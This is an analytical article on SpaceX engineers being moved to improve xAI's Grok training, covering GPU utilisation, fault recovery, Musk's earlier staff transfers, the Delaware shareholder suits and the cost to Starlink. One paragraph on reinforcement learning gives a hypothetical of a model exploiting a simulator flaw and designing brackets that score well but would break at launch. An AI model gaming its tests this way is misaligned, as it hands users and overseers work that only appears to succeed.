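The most obvious way for SpaceX's engineers to help was to raise GPU utilisation. The Information reported that xAI had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs but that their utilisation was only around 11%. Its source had seen the figure in an internal memo, apparently the one in which Nicolls called training performance embarrassing. A researcher at a rival company said that most of xAI's competitors struggled to get above 40%, but that 11% was "appallingly low".

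To calculate utilisation, engineers multiply the number of tokens a training run processes each second by the operations each token takes, then divide by the chips' theoretical maximum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends aiming for more than 40% and looking for the cause if utilisation falls below 30%. It also explains the 6 in the rule of thumb for training compute. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. Long passages take some more, because the model also compares tokens with one another.

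A hypothetical run shows what low utilisation costs. Suppose a company trains a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token, on 20 trillion tokens:

operations ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵

The cluster has 50,000 GPUs, each theoretically capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The training run takes about 14 days at 40% utilisation and 56 days at 10%. At roughly $3,800 per GPU per month, the rate implied by Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, the extra 42 days would cost about $260 million. The company could finish two such runs a month at 40% utilisation, but at 10% it would need more chips to keep Musk's promise of a new model every month.

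A training run at 10% utilisation produces the same model as it would at higher utilisation, only later. The delay does harm because it leaves researchers without time for some experiments.

The comparison between 11% and 40% may be a little unfair to xAI. The 40% benchmark usually describes a single training run in progress. The Information didn't say whether xAI's figure also counted chips that were idle between runs, though it noted that training comes in bursts because researchers stop to study their results. If half the chips were idle, an average of 11% would mean the other half ran at 22%.

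The theoretical maximum also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, since GPUs work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that, in tests of Nvidia's training software, an H100 chip performed 368 trillion operations a second on DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. That is 37% of the chip's 16-bit maximum and 19% of its 8-bit maximum.

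On the other hand, the real figure may have been even lower. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a summary of The Information's report dated 1 May, adds the second-hand detail that some teams reran completed tests to make their usage look better. But Nicolls, who could find out how xAI had calculated the figure, evidently thought the figure was bad.

### Keeping the machines running

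When a model is trained on many GPUs, groups of them usually process different pieces of text, calculate adjustments to the model, and combine those adjustments before any group starts the next step. A single faulty GPU can therefore stop all the others.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 16,384 GPUs, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days. Only 47 of the stops were planned, which leaves nearly eight unexpected ones a day. Midday heat also changed the training speed by 1% to 2%. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training because software handled most of the recovery, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). GPU utilisation was between 38% and 43%.

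The usual protection is to save the model's state at intervals, so that a failure destroys only the work done since the last save. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a cluster fails once an hour and that each save stops training for one minute. If the company saves every T minutes, it spends about 1/T of its time saving. Each failure destroys T/2 minutes of work on average, out of every 60. Together that makes

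share of time lost ≈ 1/T + T/120

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, at T = √(2 × 1 × 60), or about 11 minutes. The company then loses about 18% of its time, plus the time it takes to restart. Engineers who know nothing about how the model learns can still cut the save to six seconds, which lowers the best interval to about three and a half minutes and the loss to about 6%.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built a system that saves the model after every training step and slows training by less than 0.9%, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). On a three-month job with 9,600 GPUs, up to 97% of the time went into useful training.

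Restarting becomes the bigger problem on clusters as large as xAI's. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience at that scale. A failure came every 18 minutes and recovery took up to 10, so only 44% of the time was left for training. Meta had spent 95% to 97% of the time training on about 32,000 GPUs with the same basic approach. To reduce the loss, it divided the larger cluster into groups that each held a full copy of the model. When a machine failed, its group dropped out for repairs and the rest carried on. This cut the delay to three minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

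Good engineering can greatly shorten the time it takes to restart training. Before training can resume, the GPUs have to set up their connections with one another. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which this took 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs. Meta's customised software did it in about 200 seconds with 98,000, though the systems differ in other ways too.

Much of this should be familiar to people from Starlink. They operate thousands of satellites that nobody can go and repair, so they need software that notices a fault and works around it. Some of the faults are also similar. Meta traced 37 interruptions to seven machines that were producing wrong numbers without reporting an error, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 parameters out of two trillion had jumped to absurd values. Satellite engineers have to guard against radiation in orbit, which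 can flip bits in a computer's memory.

Aerospace engineers are also used to simulating what is impractical to test for real. Meta did the same before its GPUs arrived, simulating a 100,000-GPU job on ordinary processors. In the simulation, groups of GPUs took nine seconds to agree on which groups were healthy. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later matched that time.

Some habits from rocketry may get in the way, though. After a rocket fails, engineers normally want to know the exact cause before they fly again. But when ByteDance's software can't quickly identify a faulty machine, it removes a whole group of machines that might be at fault and restarts, because thousands of GPUs would otherwise sit idle during the search. Starlink's engineers, who manage a large fleet, may adapt to this more easily than Starship's.

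Even fault recovery raises research questions. When a group drops out of Meta's cluster, the model learns from less text in that step, which could harm it. Meta's researchers tested this on 256 GPUs and found no significant effect on the finished model. They also followed a rule, set by the machine learning experts, that training must never skip or repeat a batch of data. A newcomer from SpaceX could build such a system but would probably not know which shortcuts were safe.

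People also cause some of the interruptions to training. In one month of large jobs at ByteDance, 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses came from users' code. Across all the company's training jobs over three months, about 17% of recorded incidents were deliberate restarts, in which staff changed the code or data. Wan and colleagues compare training to a scientific experiment. Frequent changes to that experiment make the equipment harder to run.

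### Networks and training software

xAI's network problems were real, and engineers could not simply repair all of them. SpaceX had wanted to train its most advanced Grok models on three sites working together. But it ran into delays between Colossus 1 and two other sites more than ten miles away, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which relies on a Bloomberg report. Colossus 1 also had an ageing network and a mixture of old and new chips, so the faster chips had to wait for the slower ones.

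SpaceX's network engineers could replace old equipment, but they couldn't shorten the 80 microseconds or so that light takes to travel ten miles through glass fibre. Even on a single campus, in Meta's cluster, a message to a GPU in another building took 30 times as long as one to a GPU in the same rack. Meta therefore kept each copy of the model inside one building or part of one, so that only the combined adjustments had to travel further. In a much smaller cluster of 512 GPUs, assigning a job to random machines can still make it two to three times slower, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

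SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which complicates any later claim about better utilisation. If the 11% included Colossus 1, SpaceX's average would have risen when it stopped training there, even without improvements at the other sites.

The most ambitious repair was SpaceX's own training software. Musk announced on 28 May, a month before he praised the engineers, that the first version was nearly finished. SpaceX was writing it mainly in C, a language that gives close control of the hardware, for a cluster of 220,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The software came too late for the pre-training of Grok 4.5, but Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026) reports that Musk meant to use it for Grok 5.

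This project suits SpaceX unusually well because flight software programmers often write low-level code for one specific set of hardware, while most AI software has to run on many kinds of machines. But Musk didn't say who wrote the new program, so any link to the Starlink and Starship engineers is a guess.

He also claimed that it could be more than ten times as fast as JAX, Google's widely used training software, on large runs. That is hard to believe as a general comparison. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a tenfold gain would require JAX to start below 10%, unless the new software also uses less precise arithmetic. A company already at 40% could get at most two and a half times as much from the same chips. Using C wouldn't make much difference in itself, because JAX's users write in Python but the heavy arithmetic already runs as compiled code on the GPUs, so most of the gain would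 have to come from reducing the time the GPUs spend waiting.

Very high utilisation is possible on a small scale. Costello (2026), in *xAI and 10X Training*, reports more than 80% for software sold by his company, Ceramic. But the published test used an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, which avoids nearly all the network problems of a large cluster.

New chips could also make the engineers look better than they were. In the tests of Nvidia's software, GB300 systems processed about three times as many tokens per GPU as H100 systems. If Grok's training sped up threefold after a move to GB300s, the chips alone might explain it.

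### Data and human graders

A model's training text passes through a long series of programs that collect it, remove duplicates and rubbish, convert it to tokens and deliver it fast enough that the GPUs are never idle. A software engineer who has handled a constant flow of satellite measurements could do much of this work after a few weeks of learning the tools.

Choosing the text is much harder. A filter that removes every web page containing broken code, for example, also removes forum pages where people post broken programs and others repair them, and these may be some of the best material for teaching a model to fix faults. An engineer can't tell whether the filter helps by reading the pages, and even researchers have to run experiments with small models to find out. The Financial Times had named data quality as one of xAI's weaknesses, and a more reliable pipeline doesn't correct a bad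 choice of data.

The human data team's work divides in a similar way. A capable manager such as Garabedian could improve how the team recruits hundreds of experts, gives them clear instructions and checks that they would grade the same answer alike, even without having trained a model. But if Grok often stops halfway through a long programming task, a post-training researcher has to work out whether the model needs more examples of finished tasks, better feedback on unfinished ones, or a change to the reinforcement learning.

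### Deciding how the model learns

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* illustrates the judgement that model design requires. Meta chose a standard design, which uses all its parameters for every token, over a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the model. A mixture of experts saves computing, but Meta judged it less stable to train. Meta also chose fairly simple post-training methods because more complex reinforcement learning tended to be less stable and harder to scale.

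These were reasonable choices in 2024, but they didn't last. Meta's 2026 paper describes a training job for a two-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and by then reinforcement learning had become central to coding agents. So even an AI researcher's experience goes out of date within a couple of years. A rocket engineer would have to learn the old lessons and why some of them no longer hold.

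Reinforcement learning offers SpaceX's engineers more to do. They have spent years building simulators and automatic tests for flight software, and some of these could become exercises for Grok. They would also be good at noticing when a model exploits flaws in a test. For example, a model might be trained to design lighter satellite brackets, with a simulator scoring each design. If the simulator doesn't check for vibration, the model may learn to design brackets that would break during launch. Someone who has built real brackets would notice the problem, but an AI researcher might trust the high score.

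But the engineers would have much less to offer if training became unstable. A model's scores can rise for days and then collapse, or the model can get better at the tasks chosen for training and worse at everything else. Specialists in model training know which settings to check first when this happens.

Evaluation draws more evenly on engineers and researchers. Suppose one version of Grok solves 50 of 100 programming problems and the next solves 53. Any good engineer can see that the improvement could easily be chance, since the standard error on each score is about five problems. It's less obvious whether the problems resemble customers' work, or whether copies of them were in the training data and Grok had memorised the answers.

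### Would more people slow the work down?

Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large IBM operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This became known as Brooks's law, though he admitted it was an oversimplification.

He argues first that new people need teaching, and only those already doing the work can teach them. Coordination also grows, because a group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Ten people make 45 pairs, and 40 people make 780. Some work also can't be split up, however many people are available.

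Teaching the newcomers could have been a heavy burden at xAI, whose pre-training team had shrunk to a handful of people by mid-May. If ten specialists received 30 newcomers, and each newcomer needed four hours of a specialist's time a week, the teaching would fill the entire 40-hour weeks of three specialists. Musk's arrangement could have made this worse, because many of the engineers seem to have been dividing their time. An engineer who spends half the week on satellites needs nearly as much explanation as a full-time colleague but does only half as much work on Grok.

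The objection is much weaker for operations. One engineer can repair network links while another speeds up saving and a third writes software to detect bad GPUs, and none of them needs to understand the reinforcement learning. They might also free up specialists who had been dealing with broken machines. Some of the SpaceX staff had arrived by April, early enough to make teaching them worthwhile.

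Operations was also where xAI had admitted one of its worst weaknesses. If engineers raised utilisation from 11% to 33% across 500,000 GPUs, xAI would gain as much training capacity as it would from buying a million more chips and running them at 11%. Few AI researchers could offer a comparable gain. This is a strong reason to send systems engineers to the data centres, but a much weaker reason to send them to pre-training.

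Musk apparently remained worried about GPU utilisation. In November he warned engineers that they could be fired for "wasting GPUs", according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

### Staff as testers and as "parents"

SpaceX's employees can also help Grok without working on its training. On 11 August SpaceX posted a recording of a staff meeting on X, in which Musk urged people in every department to test Grok's tools and give feedback. He also announced that SpaceX would train Grok on "the sum total of all SpaceX information" (The Next Web, *Musk says SpaceX AI will out-earn rockets by September*). He told employees they would "effectively be the parents of the AI" because it would inherit their "thoughts and ideas and beliefs" (Hong reports both remarks). The plan covered the whole company, including engineers who did no work on AI.

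SpaceX's records could be valuable because they contain things the public internet mostly lacks, such as abandoned designs, failed tests and the arguments that led to a decision. But the collection must be small by the standards of pre-training. If 20,000 people each wrote 5,000 words every working day for ten years, which is surely too generous an estimate, they would produce about 330 billion tokens, less than 2% of a training set of 20 trillion. The records would probably be more useful in the later stages of training, where a small number of realistic tasks can matter a great deal.

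SpaceX also looked for such material elsewhere. In September it had discussed buying customer records from defunct start-ups to train Grok, according to *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026).

Musk's claim about beliefs is more doubtful. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* reports that he presented the plan as a way to give Grok human values. A model picks up attitudes from its training text, but engineers' work messages are mostly about valves, software faults and deadlines. They would teach Grok far more about how SpaceX works than about what its employees think is right.

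SpaceX didn't say which messages, software logs or employee records it would use, or how it would protect people's privacy. Musk also didn't explain whether employees could refuse. This matters because language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, and Grok is a public product. US export law also restricts sharing rocket technology with foreigners, so SpaceX would have to keep some of its most useful engineering records out of any public model, or train a separate model for its own staff.

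SpaceXAI's recent record with other people's data wasn't reassuring. In July a security researcher found that Grok Build was uploading much more of customers' code than it needed, and the company promised to delete all the user data it had received, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Engineers at Cursor discovered a possible problem with confidential data in the weeks before the August release of Grok Bot, a personal AI agent. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes the inquiry that followed.

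Meta had already tried something similar. In April it began recording its employees' mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents, and about 1,600 of them signed a petition against the recording. Meta paused the programme in June, after the programme exposed private conversations and performance data to the whole company. Musk announced his plan two months later.

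## Had Musk moved engineers between his companies before?

At least three times before 2026, Musk took people from one of his projects to repair or build another. He sent rocket engineers to Starlink in 2018 and brought Tesla staff to Twitter in 2022. In 2023 and 2024, staff and chips moved from Tesla towards X and xAI. The Starlink move went very well and most resembles what he tried with Grok. The Tesla transfers led to lawsuits, but the reason for those lawsuits no longer applied to SpaceX's engineers in June 2026.

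### Starlink in 2018

SpaceX launched its first two Starlink test satellites in February 2018. That June, Musk flew to the project's office in Redmond, near Seattle, and fired at least seven senior managers within hours, according to a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor, *Under pressure from Musk, SpaceX hustles to launch satellites*. Those fired included Rajeev Badyal, who ran the satellite programme, and Mark Krebs, a top designer. Reuters relied on two unnamed employees, but GeekWire reported that SpaceX had confirmed reorganising the office.

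The quarrel was mainly about testing. Badyal wanted three more rounds of test satellites, while Musk thought SpaceX could launch cheaper and simpler ones sooner. Several managers had come from Microsoft and were used to longer schedules.

Musk replaced some of them with managers from SpaceX's headquarters in California and told them to launch the first batch by the middle of 2019. Reuters didn't say whether the newcomers had worked on rockets, but Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a group of eight senior rocket engineers who knew little about satellites. Mark Juncosa, already a senior engineer on SpaceX's rockets, led the redesign. His team made the satellite flat so that many more would fit into one Falcon 9. It helped that the team understood the rocket and could change both designs together.

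SpaceX launched 60 satellites on 23 May 2019, slightly ahead of Musk's deadline. It soon lost contact with three, and none had the laser links between satellites that SpaceX added later. In effect, the first batch was the further round of testing Badyal had wanted, but in orbit and on a much larger scale. SpaceX launched an improved version in November 2019, and customers began trying the service in 2020, as planned.

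Musk's newcomers don't deserve all the credit, because they inherited two test satellites and most of the team. The satellites worked well enough for engineers to stream high-definition video and play online games within a week. About 300 people worked in Redmond in October 2018, after about 50 had left by choice that year. Badyal's group might have launched only a little later without the upheaval.

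Badyal's record in his next job is some evidence for Musk's side. Amazon hired him to lead its rival network, Kuiper, which didn't launch its first operational satellites until April 2025. But Amazon had to buy launches from other companies, and some of their rockets were late, whereas SpaceX could use its own.

### Tesla staff at Twitter

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. Within days CNBC had seen internal records that listed more than 50 Tesla employees, most of them software engineers from the team behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla North's *Elon Musk Deploying Over 50 Tesla Engineers at Twitter, Says Report* (2022) says they were "pulled to help". It also counts two engineers from the Boring Company, Musk's tunnelling business, and one from Neuralink, which makes brain implants. Business Insider (2022) says more cautiously that Tesla's staff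 had been "authorized" to work at Twitter, which doesn't show how much work each of them did there.

They included some of Tesla's most senior engineers, such as Ashok Elluswamy and Milan Kovac, both directors. But one of the five senior people Tesla North names worked in security intelligence, so not everyone in the group was a programmer.

Their best-documented task was helping to decide which of Twitter's programmers to keep. Fortune (2023) summarises Isaacson's account, in which Musk fired half the company on 3 November and 90% of some infrastructure teams. Twitter's managers objected that the site would crash. Dhaval Shroff, one of the Autopilot engineers, told them that Musk had asked for the cuts, that this was how he operated, and that they had to come up with a plan.

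Musk had to explain the arrangement under oath in mid-November, at a trial over his Tesla pay that was partly about how much he controlled the company. He testified that the Tesla engineers had volunteered, had worked after hours and had helped him evaluate Twitter's engineers for only a few days. That may be true of most of the 50, though it is hard to know how voluntary the work was when the chief executive had asked for it. But Isaacson describes Ross Nordeen, who had come from Tesla and later co-founded xAI, still working beside Musk at Twitter in late December.

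Nordeen then helped to empty a data centre in Sacramento, California. Twitter's infrastructure managers had estimated that moving the servers safely would take six to nine months, but Musk's group started loading them onto trucks over Christmas. Twitter's site was unstable for weeks. Musk later told Isaacson that the shutdown had been a mistake, because Twitter's software contained about 70,000 references to that data centre and nobody had told him. His group could see that the servers were expensive and could move them quickly but, as newcomers tend to, missed what depended on them.

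Musk said that by April 2023 Twitter had about 1,500 employees, down from just under 8,000. The company survived despite some managers' predictions of a crash, though they were right that cutting so fast was risky.

This case is weak evidence on whether outside engineers can improve a product, since the Tesla staff mostly helped Musk cut staff. It is closer to the March 2026 audit of xAI's staff than to the engineering help he announced in June. Musk's language was also similar. In November 2022 he told Twitter's staff to be "extremely hardcore" or leave with three months' pay, according to DW's *Elon Musk issues Twitter ultimatum amid Tesla earnings trial*.

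### People and chips for xAI

After Musk founded xAI in 2023, some of Tesla's AI staff moved there permanently. The best-known was Ethan Knight, who had worked on computer vision for Tesla's cars. Musk said in April 2024 that Knight would otherwise have joined OpenAI.

If so, Tesla would have lost Knight anyway. But Musk was also Tesla's chief executive, and part of his job was to persuade valuable engineers to stay. He could have offered Knight more money or a more interesting project at Tesla. Tesla's shareholders could reasonably ask how hard Musk had tried to keep Knight when the alternative was another of Musk's own companies.

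The dispute over chips was similar. In June 2024 CNBC reported, from Nvidia's internal emails, that Musk had sent X 12,000 H100 chips originally meant for Tesla. In exchange Tesla was to receive chips that X had ordered for later delivery, so Tesla's chips were delayed, apparently by several months, rather than lost. Musk replied on X that Tesla had nowhere to install the chips, as Techyes also reports. If that was true, Tesla lost little, but it would still have been fairer to let Tesla's directors make that judgement, because Musk had an interest in both companies.

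### Why it matters who owns the companies

When a chief executive moves engineers between companies with different shareholders, the shareholders who bear the cost are not the same as those who receive the benefit. They are the same when the engineers move between departments of one company, even if the decision is bad.

Suppose a transfer costs Tesla C dollars and is worth V dollars to xAI. If Musk owns a share t of Tesla and a share x of xAI, the transfer changes his wealth by

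Musk's gain = xV − tC

If Musk owned 15% of Tesla and 50% of xAI (invented figures), a transfer that cost Tesla $100 million and brought xAI $40 million would make him $5 million richer, because he would gain $20 million through xAI and lose $15 million through Tesla. The two companies together would be $60 million worse off, and Tesla's other shareholders would lose $85 million. When engineers move within a single company, his share is the same on both sides, so he gains only if the move benefits the company as a whole.

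This is why company law treats the two kinds of transfer differently. Directors and senior executives have a fiduciary duty to put the company's interests ahead of their own, and courts usually leave ordinary business decisions to them. In Delaware, where most large American companies have traditionally been registered, courts may look much more closely if someone who controls a company stands on both sides of a deal. That person may have to show that the price and the process were fair, unless independent directors or shareholders properly approved the deal.

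So Musk could lawfully lend Tesla engineers to xAI if, for example, xAI paid a fair price and Tesla's independent directors approved the loan knowing the relevant facts. A loan can breach his duty if Tesla's shareholders pay for work that benefits a company they don't own.

Founding xAI raised the related question of whether Musk had taken an opportunity that belonged to Tesla. Delaware law bars an executive from taking a business opportunity that belongs to the company. Courts consider whether the company could afford the opportunity, whether it falls within the company's line of business, whether the company had an interest in it, and whether taking it would put the executive in conflict with his duties. Musk had told investors to think of Tesla as an AI company, which supports the argument that xAI's business belonged there. But a chatbot is quite different from software that steers a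 car, and Tesla's shareholders had invested in a carmaker that wasn't selling language models.

### The Delaware lawsuits

Tesla shareholders filed three derivative lawsuits in Delaware in May and June 2024. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any damages normally go to the company. The Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) summarises the claims. The first suit, by Michael Perry, was about Musk's sales of Tesla shares and didn't depend on xAI.

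Rhode Island's public pension fund brought the second lawsuit, with a 250-page complaint. It accused Musk of taking an opportunity from Tesla by founding xAI, and of misusing Tesla's assets by hiring its employees to work for Twitter and xAI. A pension fund for Cleveland bakers and Teamsters brought the third lawsuit with two individual investors. They also accused Musk of diverting chips and of using Tesla's data to develop xAI's technology. Both suits blamed Tesla's directors for failing to supervise him.

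The directors' lawyer, Boris Feldman, argued at a hearing in October 2025 that allowing the claims about Musk's other projects could turn the court into "a corporate nanny", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Tesla Move Sparks Delaware Debate on Lawsuit Jurisdiction*. He has a point, because judges are badly placed to decide which engineer should work on which project. But the shareholders mainly complained about who benefited from those decisions, an issue courts deal with all the time.

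No court has decided whether the transfers were wrong. On 13 April 2026 Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed all three suits because they were filed in the wrong state. Tesla had announced in April 2024 that it wanted to move its legal home to Texas and adopt a rule sending derivative suits to Texas courts. Shareholders approved the plan on 13 June 2024, a few hours after the third suit was filed, with 63% of the outstanding shares in favour.

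The plaintiffs argued that the old Delaware rule should apply because it was in force when they sued. David disagreed because Tesla had publicly proposed the new rule before any of the suits, and it took effect before the defendants had appeared in court. The plaintiffs also said that Tesla had misled shareholders about the move to Texas. David replied that challenging the move as a whole wasn't enough to defeat the rule about where to sue. She declined to compare the merits of the two states' laws.

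The shareholders appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 13 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If the shareholders lose, they can still sue in Texas. Tesla accepts that Delaware law governs the substance of claims about what happened before the move, so the duties described above would still apply to Musk in those claims.

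But getting a hearing may be much harder. Texas lets companies restrict derivative suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026). In 2025 Tesla adopted a rule that only shareholders with at least 3% of its shares can bring one. In a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion in shares. Courts would still have to decide how far such a rule could block claims that began earlier in Delaware.

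### The same question in 2026

None of this prevented the Starlink and Starship engineers from working on Grok. SpaceX had owned xAI since February, so they were still working for SpaceX's shareholders. Those shareholders might think it a poor use of the engineers' time, but that is normally management's decision.

Some Tesla employees were reportedly at xAI's office in the spring of 2026, but their position was different because Tesla still had its own shareholders. Tesla's investment of about $2 billion in xAI in January had become a stake of well under 1% in SpaceX, so Tesla would receive only a tiny part of any benefit from a better Grok. It is unclear whether anyone paid Tesla for the help. If nobody did, the legal problem was the same as in 2023, though the amount may have been too small to be worth a lawsuit.

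A merger would remove it for future transfers. In October 2026 SpaceX set up a special committee of directors to evaluate a merger, and Tesla set up one to explore a closer relationship, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. A merger could also end the old lawsuits, because under Delaware law shareholders generally lose the right to sue on a company's behalf if a merger takes away their shares. Tesla's investors would then have to argue that the merger price should include the value of those claims.

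### Is a language model like a satellite?

Musk had done something similar in 2018. Both then and with Grok, he thought a team was too slow, removed its leaders and brought in people he trusted from the rocket business. The newcomers lacked experience in the field, though this hardly seemed to matter in 2018.

The two problems have some things in common. Starlink needed thousands of satellites, so cost and reliability mattered more than making each one perfect. Much the same is true of the machines in a training cluster. Musk's promise of a new model every month also resembled the Starlink method, in which SpaceX released something imperfect, saw what went wrong and quickly replaced it.

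But an engineer can calculate much of a satellite's performance before launch, because the laws governing its orbit, temperature and radio signal are well known. If a part fails, measurements sent back to Earth often show which one. A team can also replace the antenna without redesigning the solar panel. A language model is much harder to separate into parts. The same parameters help it write poetry and repair code, and researchers often can't predict what a change will do without trying it.

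The Starlink newcomers also understood the rocket, and designing the satellite required that knowledge because the rocket limited its size, shape and price. The equivalent for a language model is knowing how the chips and network limit training, but building Grok required other knowledge too.

The Grok engineers inherited a less healthy project than Starlink was in 2018. Most of Starlink's Redmond team stayed that year and its test satellites worked, while xAI had lost much of its research staff. Grok also had to catch up with models that were already better and still improving, whereas SpaceX could win in 2018 by launching the first large satellite internet network in low orbit.

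The transfers from Tesla to xAI are another reason for caution. Those employees included specialists in neural networks, the kind of program that underlies both Autopilot and Grok, so their experience was more relevant to Grok than a rocket engineer's. They may have helped xAI start quickly, but Grok was still behind in 2026.

Judging by these precedents, Musk's method was likely to make the data centres faster and more reliable, and perhaps to bring forward the next releases. It was also likely to cause some avoidable breakdowns when newcomers changed systems they didn't yet understand. The precedents give much less reason to expect that engineers from SpaceX would make Grok as good as Claude.

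## What did the move cost Starlink, Starship and SpaceX's shareholders?

The move cost very little in wages. A SpaceX director has said the company has about 20,000 people, so 50 engineers would be 0.25% of the workforce. Suppose each engineer costs SpaceX $500,000 a year, an invented figure, and spends half their time on AI. The rocket and satellite programmes would then lose about $12.5 million of work a year, or about $3 million a quarter. SpaceX (2026) reported spending $1.37 billion on research and development for those programmes in the second quarter, so the lost work would be about 0.2% of that spending.

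### Why the headcount understates the loss

The 20,000 presumably include technicians, launch crews and customer support staff, few of whom could do a senior engineer's job. Musk also said that the engineers who moved were among the best, and the best engineers often get far more done than their colleagues.

Suppose Starlink and Starship have 1,000 design engineers between them, and the top 50 each do five times as much work as a typical colleague. Together, the 1,000 do as much as 1,200 typical engineers. If the top 50 spend half their time on AI, the programmes lose 2.5% of their engineering hours but about 10% of their output, equal to the work of 125 typical engineers.

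The loss could be larger still if other people have to wait for the engineers who moved. When only one engineer fully understands an engine valve, a test flight may slip by a week because that person is in Memphis. But if the valve is already finished, the engineer's absence may not delay anything. SpaceX could also have chosen people whose projects had just ended, and colleagues who take over a job often learn to do it well.

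### Did Starlink or Starship slow down?

The table combines SpaceX's second-quarter results with third-quarter figures that EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) took from the company's next filing.

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches for Starlink and SpaceX's other own uses | 33 | 28 | 23 |
| Launches for customers | 7 | 10 | 12 |
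| Starlink subscribers at the end of the quarter | 10.3 million | 12.0 million | 13.6 million |

SpaceX launched less often as the year went on, but this is weak evidence that the move did harm. The decline began before Musk's announcement, though some SpaceX managers had already moved by then. Routine launches also depend more on rockets, launch pads and technicians than on a few dozen designers. Starship's first revenue-earning mission carried 26 of the new V3 Starlink satellites, which SpaceX estimated would add about ten times as much download capacity as a Falcon 9 launch. By that estimate, the mission would more than make up for the capacity lost from five fewer launches.

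Starship met the main target in SpaceX's prospectus, which was to begin delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026. A test flight in July achieved all its objectives, including the release of 20 V3 satellites. In August Musk told analysts that SpaceX would probably try to catch both stages of the rocket at the end of that month (Condon, 2026, *SpaceX races toward Musk’s $1 trillion dream*). The next flight may have come about four weeks late, judging by a SpaceX photograph whose file name includes Flight 14 and what looks like the date 28 September (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). Delays of a month are common for a rocket in development, and nothing connects this one with the work on Grok.

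Starlink added 1.7 million subscribers in the second quarter and 1.6 million in the third. Analysts had expected 2.29 million in the third, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). A shortage of engineers could explain the shortfall, but so could prices, marketing or over-optimistic analysts. Profits showed no damage. Analysts had forecast a second-quarter operating margin of 35.9% for Starlink's division, according to *SpaceX earnings preview* (Otto, 2026). The actual margin was 38.6%, and it rose to 45% in the third quarter.

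These figures rule out large immediate harm, but the transfers could still cause harm later. Most of Starlink's customers in 2026 used satellites that engineers had designed years earlier. If the transfers slowed the design of new ones, the effect might not appear until 2027, when SpaceX plans to start launching its next satellites for mobile phones.

### Which business paid for which?

SpaceX reports three divisions: space (the rockets), connectivity (mostly Starlink) and AI, which includes the social network X. The figures below are in billions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from the prospectus, and New Space Economy (2026) also gives the main ones. Capital spending is money for buildings and equipment, here mainly data centres and chips.

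| Period | AI revenue | AI operating result | AI capital spending | Connectivity revenue | Connectivity operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.20 | −6.36 | 12.7 | 11.4 | +4.42 |
| January–March 2026 | 0.82 | −2.47 | 7.7 | 3.26 | +1.19 |
| April–June 2026 | 2.56 | −1.26 | 15.8 | 4.29 | +1.66 |
| July–September 2026 | 7.56 | probably a profit | 16.4 | 5.25 | +2.37 |

The AI division's third-quarter result is inferred from other figures. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, and subtracting connectivity's share leaves about $420 million for AI and space combined. The space division lost more than $500 million in each of the two previous quarters. The AI division therefore made money unless the space division swung to a profit of more than $420 million.

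Until then, Starlink had been paying for much of the AI division's losses. Its operating profit in the first half of 2026 was $2.84 billion, enough to cover about three-quarters of the division's $3.73 billion loss, with nothing left for Starship.

But Starlink could not have paid for the data centres. Its division earned $4.7 billion in that half-year, before depreciation and share-based pay, and spent $2.7 billion on its own equipment. The remaining $2 billion was less than a tenth of the $23.6 billion that SpaceX invested in AI. Most of the rest had to come from investors and lenders. The June share sale raised far more than Starlink could, and on 26 June, two days before Musk's post, SpaceX borrowed another $25 billion through bonds. Interest on the bonds, at an average rate of 5.855%, comes to almost $1.5 billion a year.

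SpaceX's cash fell from $93.5 billion at the end of June to $51.3 billion three months later, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), though the company may have moved some of the difference into securities rather than spent it. Boucher reports that SpaceX expected to roughly double its total capital spending in the fourth quarter, to between $35 billion and $40 billion.

### How much of the AI money came from Grok?

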